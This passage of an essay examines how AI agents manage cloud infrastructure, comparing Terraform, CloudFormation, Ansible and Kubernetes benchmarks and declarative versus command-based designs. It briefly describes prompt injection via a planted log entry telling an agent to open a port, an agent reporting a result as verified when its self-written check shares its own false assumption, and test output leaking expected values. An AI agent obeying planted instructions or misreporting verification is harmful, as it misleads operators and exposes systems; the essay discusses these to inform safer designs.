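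Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison with 2026 models, though newer tests cover some of the interfaces separately. In *AliyunConsoleAgent* (2026), GPT-5.5 completed 62% of 278 tasks in Alibaba Cloud's web console on a single try, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview completed 65%. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a shell with full administrator rights and 12 tasks, such as setting up a distributed storage system or recovering a damaged database. The best combination of model and software, Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code, achieved a perfect result in 77.8% of its attempts.

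The InfraBench agents were better at getting a service working than at making the repair last or cleaning up afterward. Across 18 combinations of model and software, they passed 91.5% of the checks on whether the system worked, 80.9% on whether the repair would last, and 38.9% on cleanup, although the cleanup checks came from only two tasks. Some agents changed a running system without saving the change to its configuration, so a restart could undo the repair. Declaring the configuration file's content would guard against that mistake. But InfraBench didn't include agents that worked only through declarations, so its results don't show whether they would have done better.

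A fair comparison also has to ensure that agents use the interface they are assigned. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) compares ordinary command-line tools with tools offered through MCP, a standard way of connecting models to outside services. Agents assigned the MCP tools used them exclusively in only six of 21 runs. Changing the prompt didn't solve this, but removing the alternative did. A team that wants an agent to work through declarations should probably remove its other access too.

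### From valid text to the right result

Larger benchmarks test only declarations. In 2024, Kon and colleagues published IaC-Eval, a set of Terraform tasks. According to Jouini, GPT-4 solved 19.36% of them, compared with 86.6% of the tasks in a Python test. One reason for the gap is how much detail a model has to know. Terraform can manage more than 1,000 types of resource in Amazon's cloud alone, each with its own properties, which change between versions.

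A declaration can succeed at four levels:

- It parses if a program can read its structure.
- It passes the schema if its properties exist and have the right kind of value.
- It deploys if the cloud accepts it and creates the resources.
- It does what was asked if the result fulfills the user's request.

Jouini's 186 tasks, an updated selection from IaC-Eval, show how success falls from level to level. `terraform validate` covers both parsing and the schema. Producing a plan is a weaker substitute for deployment, and Rego rules represent the request. These are the results for a single attempt without any outside help:

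| Tests passed | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Validation | 59.1% | 84.9% |
| Validation and plan | 51.1% | 77.4% |
| Validation, plan and rules for the request | 41.4% | 62.4% |

GPT-5.4 is much better than GPT-4o at writing valid Terraform. But about 19% of each model's configurations that produced a plan failed the rules. Some of the rules were faulty, and GPT-5.4's valid configurations may include harder tasks, which would hide some improvement. Still, as models make fewer formal errors, mistakes about the request become a larger share of their failures, rising from 17% for GPT-4o to 40% for GPT-5.4.

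*Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* tested generated code by deploying it. Its 153 tasks use CloudFormation, partly because Amazon groups everything a template creates into a stack, and deleting the stack returns the test account to its original condition. Six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek produced a deployable template on the first try an average of 24.6% of the time. With error messages and up to 15 attempts, this rose to 74.8%.

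For 51 of these tasks, a cloud engineer also wrote down which resources and properties the request required. On average, 58.8% of the final templates had all the required resources and 40.5% had all the required properties, but only 25.2% had both. The feedback had mainly helped the models write templates that Amazon would accept as valid, and Amazon has no way to check a template against what the user wanted.

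Success at one level also doesn't predict success at the next. *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz, 2026) had seven models write 510 configurations each. GPT-5.4 had the highest share of valid configurations, 85.3% compared with 80.4% for Claude Opus 4. But only 73.1% of GPT-5.4's valid configurations produced a plan, compared with 88.5% of Claude's. Overall, 71% of Claude's configurations and 62% of GPT-5.4's produced a plan.

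In 346 of the 413 failed plans, the configuration declared a variable but gave it no value. The most common error in the CloudFormation benchmark was similar, and some of the missing values were details that the request hadn't supplied, such as an email address for notifications. Leaving a blank for the user is better than inventing an address, but an automatic test counts it as a failure. An example in the prompt can also lead a model to leave values out. When Vargas and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 a sample configuration, the number of plans it produced fell from 185 to 133 out of 255, because the model copied the sample's use of variables.

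Users rarely list every security setting they expect, and models often miss them. Even when the prompt listed the exact security checks, only 1.4% of GPT-5.4's valid configurations passed all the checks of the scanner Checkov. Claude Opus 4 did best, with 23.1%.

All these benchmarks test the creation of new infrastructure, so a model has no existing database to delete. The DataTalks.Club loss, by contrast, involved existing resources and a misplaced state record. *SWE-InfraBench* (Tarasova, Balp-Straffon and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to ordinary maintenance because models must edit existing projects. Its 100 tasks use Amazon's Cloud Development Kit, in which a Python program generates a CloudFormation template. The researchers call this approach imperative because developers write a program, but the template is still a declaration that CloudFormation carries out.

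In SWE-InfraBench, the model receives a request and the whole project, which averages ten files and 30,000 characters. The best of 20 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 34% of the tasks on the first try. It passed 53.1% of the individual tests, so many of its failed solutions were partly right. The benchmark appeared in June 2026, but the models tested date from early 2025 or before, and current ones would probably do much better. The tests check for the components that the request describes, so they may not detect damage to other parts of the project.

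### What feedback can fix

A program can check a declaration before anything runs, so an agent can correct many of its errors without changing the real system. Jouini found that GPT-4o solved 41.4% of tasks unaided, 70.4% when it could look up the provider's documentation, and 84.4% when it also received error messages and could try up to three more times.

Documentation and error messages help in different ways. If a model invents a property, the error message reports that the property doesn't exist but usually doesn't give the correct name, so a model that doesn't know the name can only guess again. Invented properties caused 39% of the failures that remained after retries for Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, a small open model, but only 7% for GPT-4o.

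Retries soon stop helping. GPT-4o made nearly all its gains by the second attempt. Palavalli and Santolucito (2024) had similarly found in *Using a Feedback Loop for LLM-based Infrastructure as Code Generation* that each further round of errors and warnings helped less until the improvement stopped.

In the deployability benchmark, improvement lasted longer, with the average success rate rising from 51.6% within five attempts to 70.7% within ten and 74.8% within fifteen. Its tasks were larger, and the models got less information at first. After an error, a model received only the name of the failed stage, and it got the full error message only if two such hints didn't help. These full messages produced most of the gains. Keeping the whole conversation in context also helped. Without it, Claude 3.5 often reintroduced errors it had already fixed, and needed an average of 5.41 attempts instead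 of 4.55.

Feedback can also reveal the answer. In SWE-InfraBench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 34% to 44% after one round of brief feedback and to 64% after one round with the full test output. Tarasova and colleagues warn that this output often contains the exact values the tests expect, so a model could copy them without understanding the problem. In the deployability benchmark, all six models exceeded 90% with help from an engineer, but the engineer could see the correct template, which real users don't have, and gave hints such as which address range to add to a network.

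Errors from the cloud are often harder to use than errors from a validator. Li and colleagues point out that a request may be rejected because of outdated information, a hidden dependency, an exhausted quota or another change in progress, and the agent has to work out which. An agent that misdiagnoses a temporary conflict might introduce errors into a correct declaration by trying to fix it.

Khan, Wasif and colleagues (2025) built validators into a system of eight specialized agents, described in *Multi-Agent Code-Orchestrated Generation for Reliable Infrastructure-as-Code*. It works roughly as follows:

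1. One agent turns the request into a graph of resources and the connections between them.
2. Another fits the graph to the provider's current schema.
3. A third writes the Terraform code, while a grammar blocks any text that Terraform or the provider wouldn't accept.
4. A program translates the code back into a graph and compares it with the planned one.
5. Other agents check validity, security and cost, and try the deployment in a sandbox.
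6. If a check fails, the system maps the error to a small edit and tries again.

Khan and colleagues report that GPT-5 scored 12.5% on IaC-Eval with a few examples in the prompt, 54.9% with hints from similar solved tasks, and 74.0% with the full system. Removing the sandbox lowered the full system's score to 56.9%, the largest drop for any single component. However, they describe the full system's scores as "placeholder values" in the caption of their main results table, and repeat the same numbers elsewhere without explanation. The 12.5% is also surprisingly low, since GPT-4 scored 19.36% on the original benchmark. The design is plausible, but these numbers are weak evidence that it works.

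### Turning a request into a rule

To test whether a declaration does what was asked, a benchmark needs a version of the request that a program can check. Suppose the request is "create an encrypted PostgreSQL database with 100 gigabytes of storage". A Rego rule for the plan might be:

```
package terraform

default fulfilled := false

fulfilled if {
    some r in input.resource_changes
    r.type == "aws_db_instance"
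    r.change.after.engine == "postgres"
    r.change.after.allocated_storage == 100
    r.change.after.storage_encrypted == true
}
```

The rule requires one planned resource that meets all four conditions. It doesn't prescribe the rest of the configuration, so different solutions can pass. It would also accept a database that anyone on the internet can reach, because the rule's author didn't forbid that, and it would reject an Aurora database, which uses a different resource type, even if the user would have been happy with one.

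Rules can easily be too strict. After GPT-4o's retries, 14 of Jouini's tasks still failed only at the rules. In 11 of them, the rules required particular labels that weren't in the request, such as a storage bucket named `example`. Jouini traced the other three to faulty rules, two of which were self-contradictory, so none of the 14 clearly shows that GPT-4o misunderstood a request. Jouini didn't analyze GPT-5.4's 28 rule failures in the same way, so its 62.4% may also be too low.

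Writing good tests takes a lot of work. For SWE-InfraBench, a model drafted each task with its tests, and two other models criticized the draft, checking among other things whether the tests would accept different valid solutions. Engineers then reviewed the result, each finishing about five tasks a day.

Researchers can sometimes check an agent's declaration against the real system instead of writing a rule for each case. *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (2025) tests agents on drift, such as a server that someone added by hand. The agent has to update the Terraform configuration to match, and succeeds if `terraform plan` then finds no differences. The researchers could check 372 cases this way. This works only because the desired state already exists in the running system.

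Asking another model to judge the result is easier but may be much less reliable. In experiments by Khan and colleagues, a model approved 68% of GPT-5's unaided answers, while the benchmark's tests passed 12.5%. The benchmark's rules may have been too strict, and the doubts about the paper's other numbers apply here too, but a gap this large is a reason not to rely on a model's approval alone.

For everyday requests, nobody has written a rule in advance to check the declaration, so a team might ask the agent to write both. The agent can then make the same mistake in each. Suppose a user asks that only the office be able to connect to a database. The agent wrongly assumes that the office uses the address range `10.0.0.0/16`, which covers the whole company. It writes a firewall rule that admits this range, then a Rego rule that requires it. The plan passes, and the agent reports that it has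 verified the result. The Rego rule would catch a typing error in the declaration but not the false assumption, because both texts contain it.

The multi-agent system has a similar weakness. Comparing the Terraform code with the planned graph can detect a missing resource, but if the first agent misread the request, the graph and the code will contain the same mistake. *ARPaCCino* uses a single agent to write the policy and correct the Terraform code. An outside expert must approve each policy before the system uses it, because Open Policy Agent can check a policy's syntax but not its meaning.

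A second model could write the rule from the user's original words, without seeing the declaration. This would catch some misunderstandings, but two models may make the same assumption, especially if the request is ambiguous. In the office example, it would be safer to ask the user for the address range, or to try connecting from a computer elsewhere in the company.

### A repair that fixes nothing

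Repairs offer another way to test whether a model does what was asked, because the problem is known in advance. Chauhan (2026), in *IaC-Guard-V*, collected 50 Terraform files and 20 Kubernetes files with known security problems. After a model edits a file, the Checkov scanner tests it in this order:

1. The file must parse.
2. The security problem must be gone.
3. The scanner must not find any new kind of problem.

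Chauhan also measured how many lines the model changed, but a large edit didn't count as a failure.

One of the files describes a template for new servers whose disks aren't encrypted. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made this change:

```
  resource "aws_launch_configuration" "lc" {
    instance_type = "t2.micro"
-   associate_public_ip_address = true
+   associate_public_ip_address = false
  }
```

The new servers no longer get a public internet address, which looks like a sensible security improvement, but their disks are still unencrypted. The file parses, so the edit fails only at the second test. After seeing the scanner's result, the model made the right change:

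```
+   root_block_device {
+     encrypted = true
+   }
```

A reviewer who saw only the first edit might well have approved it. To notice the error, they would have had to compare the edit with the original problem.

Chauhan tried three methods. In the first, the model received the file and a general instruction to fix its security problem. In the second, the prompt also named the problem and the affected resource. The third used the second prompt and then allowed up to two retries with the scanner's results. These are the shares of Terraform files that passed all three tests:

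| Model | General instruction | Problem named | Problem named, with retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 46% | 34% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44% | 32% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50% | 42% | 70% |

Every edited Terraform file parsed, so parsing did not show whether a repair worked. Retries helped all three models, and nearly all the successes came by the second attempt. With retries, the models fixed 97% of the missing-encryption problems, which usually require one extra line, but only 47% of the insecure default settings. The Kubernetes files were easier, and both Claude models repaired all 20 with every method.

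The low scores for single attempts are partly due to the setup. The general instruction didn't identify the problem, so a model could fix a different, real weakness and still fail. Naming the problem lowered every model's Terraform score, although it should have helped. Chauhan suggests that the models had trouble returning the whole file inside a JSON structure, and that they focused on the named resource when others in the file had the same problem. The second test applies to the whole file, so a model could fix the named resource and still fail.

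With retries, the model gets feedback from the same scanner used to score its repairs, so 92% is the share of files for which Claude Opus 4.6 could satisfy Checkov. Some bad repairs could also pass. If a model deleted the insecure resource from a larger file, the scanner would no longer find the original problem and might find no new ones. The earlier edit that encrypted the shop's database, but would have replaced it with an empty one, could pass too. Running `terraform plan` against a live system would reveal both mistakes, but Chauhan's files come from Checkov's own test collection and don't correspond to a live system.

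## Tasks that need commands, and the dispute over agents

Benchmarks for declarations mostly test whether a model can create or repair infrastructure meant to last. Administrators also do work that leaves no lasting configuration, such as reading logs, restarting a server or restoring a backup. An agent can do a task through a declaration only if a description of the end state captures what the user wants.

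| Task | Example | Does an end state describe it? | A check that suits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting configuration | Make nginx listen on port 8080 | Yes | Apply twice, then request a page from another machine |
| Reading and diagnosis | Find out why pages load slowly | No, because nothing should change | Use a read-only account, and test the suspected cause separately |
| One-time event | Replace a leaked access key | Only awkwardly | Confirm that the new key works and the old one fails |
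| Data migration | Convert prices from euros to cents | Only the new columns | Compare every new value with the old one |

An agent diagnosing a problem should produce an answer and leave the system unchanged. Its specification is therefore nearly all frame condition, meaning a statement of what must not change. The agent could satisfy that by doing nothing, so someone also has to check the answer. For example, if the agent blames a slow database query, an engineer can time that query. A read-only account enforces the frame condition better than comparing the system's state before and after. Reading still has risks, because logs may contain passwords and a large query can slow down a database for everyone.

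A restart ends in the state "nginx is running", which was also true before. Adding a time makes the restart declarable, as in "nginx started after 14:00 on December 5". The first run restarts nginx and the second changes nothing. `kubectl rollout restart` works roughly this way. It writes the current time into a Deployment's description, and the controller replaces the containers because the description has changed.

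Restoring a backup does not work as a desired state that a controller keeps enforcing. "The orders table matches the 2 a.m. backup" is true just after someone restores the backup and false as soon as a customer orders something. A controller that kept enforcing it would delete every new order. In the notation of the Anvil proofs, lasting configuration requires ◇□match, a match that eventually holds and keeps holding, while restoring a backup requires only ◇match, a match that holds at some point.

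For a migration, the end state leaves out how the old data becomes the new data. Suppose an agent converts a shop's prices with this command:

```
UPDATE products SET price = price * 100;
```

As with the copied biographies, comparing schemas can't show whether the command has run. If it runs twice, a product that costs 5 euros ends up at 50,000 cents. It is safer to fill a new column and keep the old one until a query has compared them:

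```
UPDATE products SET price_cents = price * 100;

SELECT count(*) FROM products
WHERE price_cents IS DISTINCT FROM price * 100;    -- expect 0
```

Running this update twice does no harm, and the query counts every product whose new price is missing or wrong.

### How declarative tools admit commands

The makers of declarative tools have long accepted that some work needs commands. More than half of the public Chef cookbooks in the 2013 study contained at least one command.

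In Ansible, a shell task can run anything. Its author can add a guard, such as `creates`, which makes Ansible skip the command if a certain file exists:

```
- name: the shop's database has its tables
  ansible.builtin.shell: /opt/shop/create-tables.sh
  args:
    creates: /opt/shop/tables-created
```

The guard replaces the comparison of desired and actual state with a test for one file. If the script creates that file and then fails, Ansible will not run it again. If someone deletes the tables but leaves the file, Ansible will skip the script and report no problem. Ansible's *shell.py* lists no support for diff mode, so a reviewer who uses check mode can learn that the command would run but not what it would change.

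Whoever writes a shell task can also define what counts as a change. CIQ's *Achieving idempotency with shell commands* recommends using an ordinary module where possible. For other cases, it gives an example task that deletes a file with `rm -fv` and reports a change only if "removed" appears in the output. An agent writing a shell task may write both the command and the test for whether it changed anything, whereas an ordinary module's developers write that test themselves.

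Terraform's embedded commands are called provisioners. HashiCorp's *Use provisioners to perform post-apply operations* tells users to exhaust all alternatives first, because Terraform can't predict what a provisioner will do. A plan lists a new server but not the provisioner's effects on it. By default, a provisioner runs only once, right after Terraform creates the resource, so correcting its script later doesn't change existing servers or appear in a plan.

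A provisioner can also run just before Terraform destroys a resource, for instance to save a server's logs. If an agent deletes the server's whole block, it also deletes the provisioner, so Terraform destroys the server without saving the logs. To avoid this, HashiCorp advises setting the resource's `count` to 0, applying that change, and only then deleting the block.

Since version 1.14, Terraform has also had actions, operations that a provider's developers build in, such as restarting a virtual machine or clearing cached web pages. A user can run one directly with `terraform apply -invoke`, or attach it to a resource so that it runs after Terraform creates or updates that resource. The plan names the action before it runs, so a reviewer can learn more from the plan than with a provisioner. But according to HashiCorp's *Invoke an action*, actions don't affect the state of resources, so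 a later plan can't show whether the action worked. One action starts a program on Amazon's Lambda service, and that program could do anything its permissions allow.

An attached action may also run unexpectedly. If a colleague changes the resource by hand, the next `terraform apply` corrects the drift. That correction counts as an update, so it triggers the action even though the configuration hasn't changed. Spacelift, which sells a service for running Terraform, notes that only a few providers offer actions so far and that actions can't yet run when Terraform destroys a resource.

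A Kubernetes object called a Job runs a program until it finishes successfully. If the program fails, Kubernetes runs it again after 10 seconds, then 20, then 40, and by default stops after six retries. Success depends on how the program exits, so a migration that corrupts every price and then exits normally counts as complete.

Kubernetes' *Jobs* warns that a program may sometimes start twice, even if the Job asks for a single run. A Job containing the first price conversion could therefore multiply the prices by 10,000. GoLinuxCloud's *Kubernetes Jobs with Examples* explains that reapplying a completed Job's file doesn't rerun the Job. But if someone has deleted the Job, reapplying the file creates a new one and runs the program again.

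Crossplane has added a similar feature, the Operation, which runs once to completion instead of continually correcting the system. A scheduled version, meant for tasks such as backups and certificate rotation, is still in alpha.

### The arguments for and against

The case for declarations often starts with the record they leave. In Microsoft's *Platform Engineering for the Agentic AI era* (2026), company employees Arnaud Lheureux and David Wright call infrastructure code the system of record for large organizations today. It gives those organizations a desired state, a version history, plans that people can review, and a way to correct drift.

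Dortort's *Agentic AI is reintroducing ClickOps* starts from the failures of ClickOps, engineers' slang for changing systems by hand through a website or one-off commands. If an agent responds to heavy traffic by raising a Deployment to five copies with `kubectl patch`, the only explanation may be a sentence in the agent's log. Dortort argues that a log records what happened, but a team can rebuild its systems from a declaration because it specifies what should exist.

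Some of these advantages come from version control. A shell script that an agent submitted for review would also have an author, a reviewer and a history, but review would not give it a plan or a way to detect drift.

Dortort also objects that an agent may act differently each time it receives the same prompt, whereas Terraform produces the same plan from the same inputs. An agent that writes Terraform code is just as unpredictable, but a reviewer can read the finished code before anything happens. This also helps against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in something the agent reads, such as a log entry. If the planted instruction is to open a port to the internet, the agent might add the open port to a declaration, but a reviewer or a rule then has a chance to catch it.

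The Microsoft post only partly argues for declarations. Lheureux and Wright predict that the authoritative record will move to security policies, approved designs and diagrams, backed by a log of what the agent did. Terraform code would become one output format among several. But most policies are prohibitions or general requirements. An account with no databases satisfies "All databases must be encrypted", so checking that policy couldn't have revealed that the DataTalks.Club database was missing. Some text would still have to state that this particular database should exist. Microsoft sells the cloud and the coding agents that the post recommends, although Lheureux describes the views as personal.

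The maintainers of Crossplane, who are promoting their own project, emphasize enforcement. If all changes go through one Kubernetes interface, the cluster can check permissions and company rules before it stores a change. Their example is a rule requiring approval for production changes during office hours. In many companies such rules exist only in wikis, tickets and chat messages, which an agent may never read.

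However, Kubernetes runs the same checks on a direct `kubectl patch`, so this protection comes from the shared interface and doesn't require a declaration. CloudWeaver, the prototype from Li and colleagues, likewise checks agents' direct requests to the cloud before forwarding them. Neither system can check the commands an agent runs in a server's shell, which can change files without sending a request to the cluster or the cloud.

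Webframp takes the other side in the 2026 essay *You Were Never Declaring State. You Were Observing by Hand*, arguing that people wrote declarations because their tools couldn't inspect the system. An engineer looked at the system, decided what it should be, and wrote that down for the tool. Agents can inspect the system themselves. Webframp uses a product called Swamp to record an account's networks, databases and firewall rules as structured data, and compares versions of that data to find drift.

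Two observations of a system can show that something changed but not which version is right. If nginx listened on port 8080 on Monday and 8008 on Tuesday, an agent can't tell whether the change was a mistake unless it knows what someone intended. Webframp concedes that people still have to state their intent when they create something new, set a compliance rule or choose a version to return to. Webframp would keep that intent in workflows and data schemas instead of configuration files, so a reviewer might have to gather it from several places.

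Webframp's argument is stronger for resources that no declaration covers. Terraform reads only the resources in its record, so an agent that surveys the whole account could find a forgotten server that Terraform would miss.

The essay also promotes Swamp, for which Webframp wrote an extension. In RedMonk's *"Absolute AI Maximalist" Adam Jacob on Building Software That Builds Software*, Jacob says he is Swamp's chief executive and was previously chief technology officer of the company behind Chef. Nick Stinemates appears as a co-founder on the podcast Infrastructure Frontiers, and a user named nickstinemates posted the essay on Hacker News.

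37signals' *Leaning imperative* objects to declarations for a different reason and concerns human operators, not AI. 37signals, a software company that gave up Kubernetes when it left the cloud, prefers tools that show each step. When a command fails, the error shows what failed and where. The company's engineers write for a colleague just woken by an alert at 3 a.m.

Their main example is an outage at Reddit. After a Kubernetes upgrade, a network configuration file still used the old name, "master", for the machines that control the cluster. The engineers had to find this error while the cluster kept trying to correct itself. An agent would face the same difficulty, because the state it reads may change before it finishes its diagnosis.

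Explicit steps can still leave the result unclear. The article prints a Chef excerpt that creates a virtual machine with a long `virt-install` command. A reader can look up every option, but the excerpt shows no guard to check whether the machine already exists. Without one, a second run would try to create it again. 37signals, which builds its own open-source deployment tool, Kamal, acknowledges that many tools mix declarative and imperative styles.

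### Changing first and declaring afterwards

Engineers who have declarations still bypass them to fix urgent incidents, try out settings quickly, and turn on extra logging while they look for a fault, according to interviews at a large cloud provider reported in *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents*. The paper's system, NSync, lets them make such changes directly and then updates the Terraform configuration to match.

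NSync relies on the cloud's audit log, which records changes to cloud resources whether someone makes them through Terraform, the website or the command line. It works as follows:

1. A program removes requests that only read data, along with repeated attempts.
2. A language model labels each remaining request as creating, deleting, updating, attaching or detaching something.
3. Fixed rules reduce these to the lasting changes. For example, attaching a disk and detaching it again cancel out.
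4. An agent edits the configuration. One tool shows it which differences remain and where they belong in the code, and another asks it to review its own edits.
5. After a success, the agent can save what it learned about the project for next time.

The researchers drew their 372 test cases from five public Terraform projects with between 47 and 1,930 resources. They compared NSync with an agent that used the same model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but had only general tools for editing files and running commands.

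| | Correct on one attempt | At least one of three attempts correct |
|---|---|---|
| General agent | 49% | 71% |
| NSync | 80% | 97% |

The general agent sometimes failed to follow Terraform's long plans and concluded that applying the old configuration would solve the problem, although this would have undone the change. The tool that lists the remaining differences mattered most. On one project, removing it lowered NSync's success rate over three attempts from 98% to 60%.

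A team would have a harder time recognizing the failures than the researchers did, because the researchers had a complete record of the correct result to compare with. A team's record doesn't include a server that someone created by hand, so if NSync overlooked that server, `terraform plan` wouldn't reveal the omission.

NSync also treats every direct change as one that should stay. If an agent opens a port by mistake, NSync will add the open port to the configuration, and every later comparison with the cloud will find no difference. Unless a person reviews each update, the configuration then records what happened and can no longer be used to check it independently. Li and colleagues add that such systems act only after the configuration and the cloud have diverged. Until the systems update the configuration, anyone who runs `terraform apply` may reverse an emergency fix.

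Dortort would allow direct changes only as an exception, for example during a spreading failure at night. The agent could make only reversible changes, such as adding copies or returning to an earlier version, and would have to write a structured record before each one. The team would save the system's state beforehand and update the declaration afterwards.

### A mixed interface for the nginx server

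NSync couldn't manage the nginx example, because an edit to a file inside a server doesn't appear in the cloud's audit log. A team could instead give its agent three ways to work on that server:

- The agent may read configuration files, logs and open ports through an account that can't change anything or read private keys.
- It proposes lasting changes as edits to the Ansible playbook, which a deployment system applies after a person approves them.
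- For everything else, it may request an action from a short list that it can't edit.

Each action has a precondition and a result to check. Unlike the predicate D, this check can compare the system before and after the action:

| Action | Precondition | Result to check |
|---|---|---|
| `reload_nginx` | `nginx -t` finds no errors in the configuration | New worker processes are running, and the declared port answers from another machine |
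| `restart_nginx` | The same, and nobody has restarted nginx in the last ten minutes | The main process started after the request, and the declared port answers |
| `restore_site` | The backup is complete, and a copy of the current pages exists | Every restored file matches its checksum in the backup |

Suppose a user reports that nginx should answer on port 8080 but doesn't. The request might proceed like this:

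1. The agent reads the configuration file, which specifies port 8080, and finds that nginx is listening on port 9090. The file changed at 14:05, but nginx's worker processes have been running since 9:12, so they are still using the old settings.
2. The agent asks the deployment system to run the playbook in check mode. Ansible reports no changes, so running the playbook again wouldn't help.
3. The agent tells the user that reloading nginx will close port 9090. The user agrees.
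4. The agent requests `reload_nginx`. A program outside the agent's control runs `nginx -t`, reloads nginx and fetches a page on port 8080 from another machine. The page arrives.
5. The agent notices that the playbook has no handler to reload nginx when the file changes, and proposes one:

```
     - name: the configuration file has this content
       ansible.builtin.copy:
         dest: /etc/nginx/conf.d/site.conf
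         content: "server { listen 8080; }\n"
+      notify: reload nginx

+  handlers:
+    - name: reload nginx
+      ansible.builtin.service:
+        name: nginx
+        state: reloaded
```

6. A person approves the edit. The deployment system changes the port on a test machine to confirm that the handler works, then runs the playbook on the real server, where Ansible reports no changes.

The new handler alone wouldn't have helped the user, because the file was already correct, and the reload alone would have let the same fault recur the next time the port changed.

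The actions on the list have to stay specific. An action called `run_command` would bring back every problem of the shell, and nothing could be proved about the rest of the playbook. But a short list won't cover every incident, and recovering a damaged database may take steps that nobody anticipated. The agent could then work out a procedure on a disposable copy and ask a person to run it or add it to the list, but this takes time during an outage. Nobody appears to have measured how well agents work with such a list, or how often it would lack the action they need.
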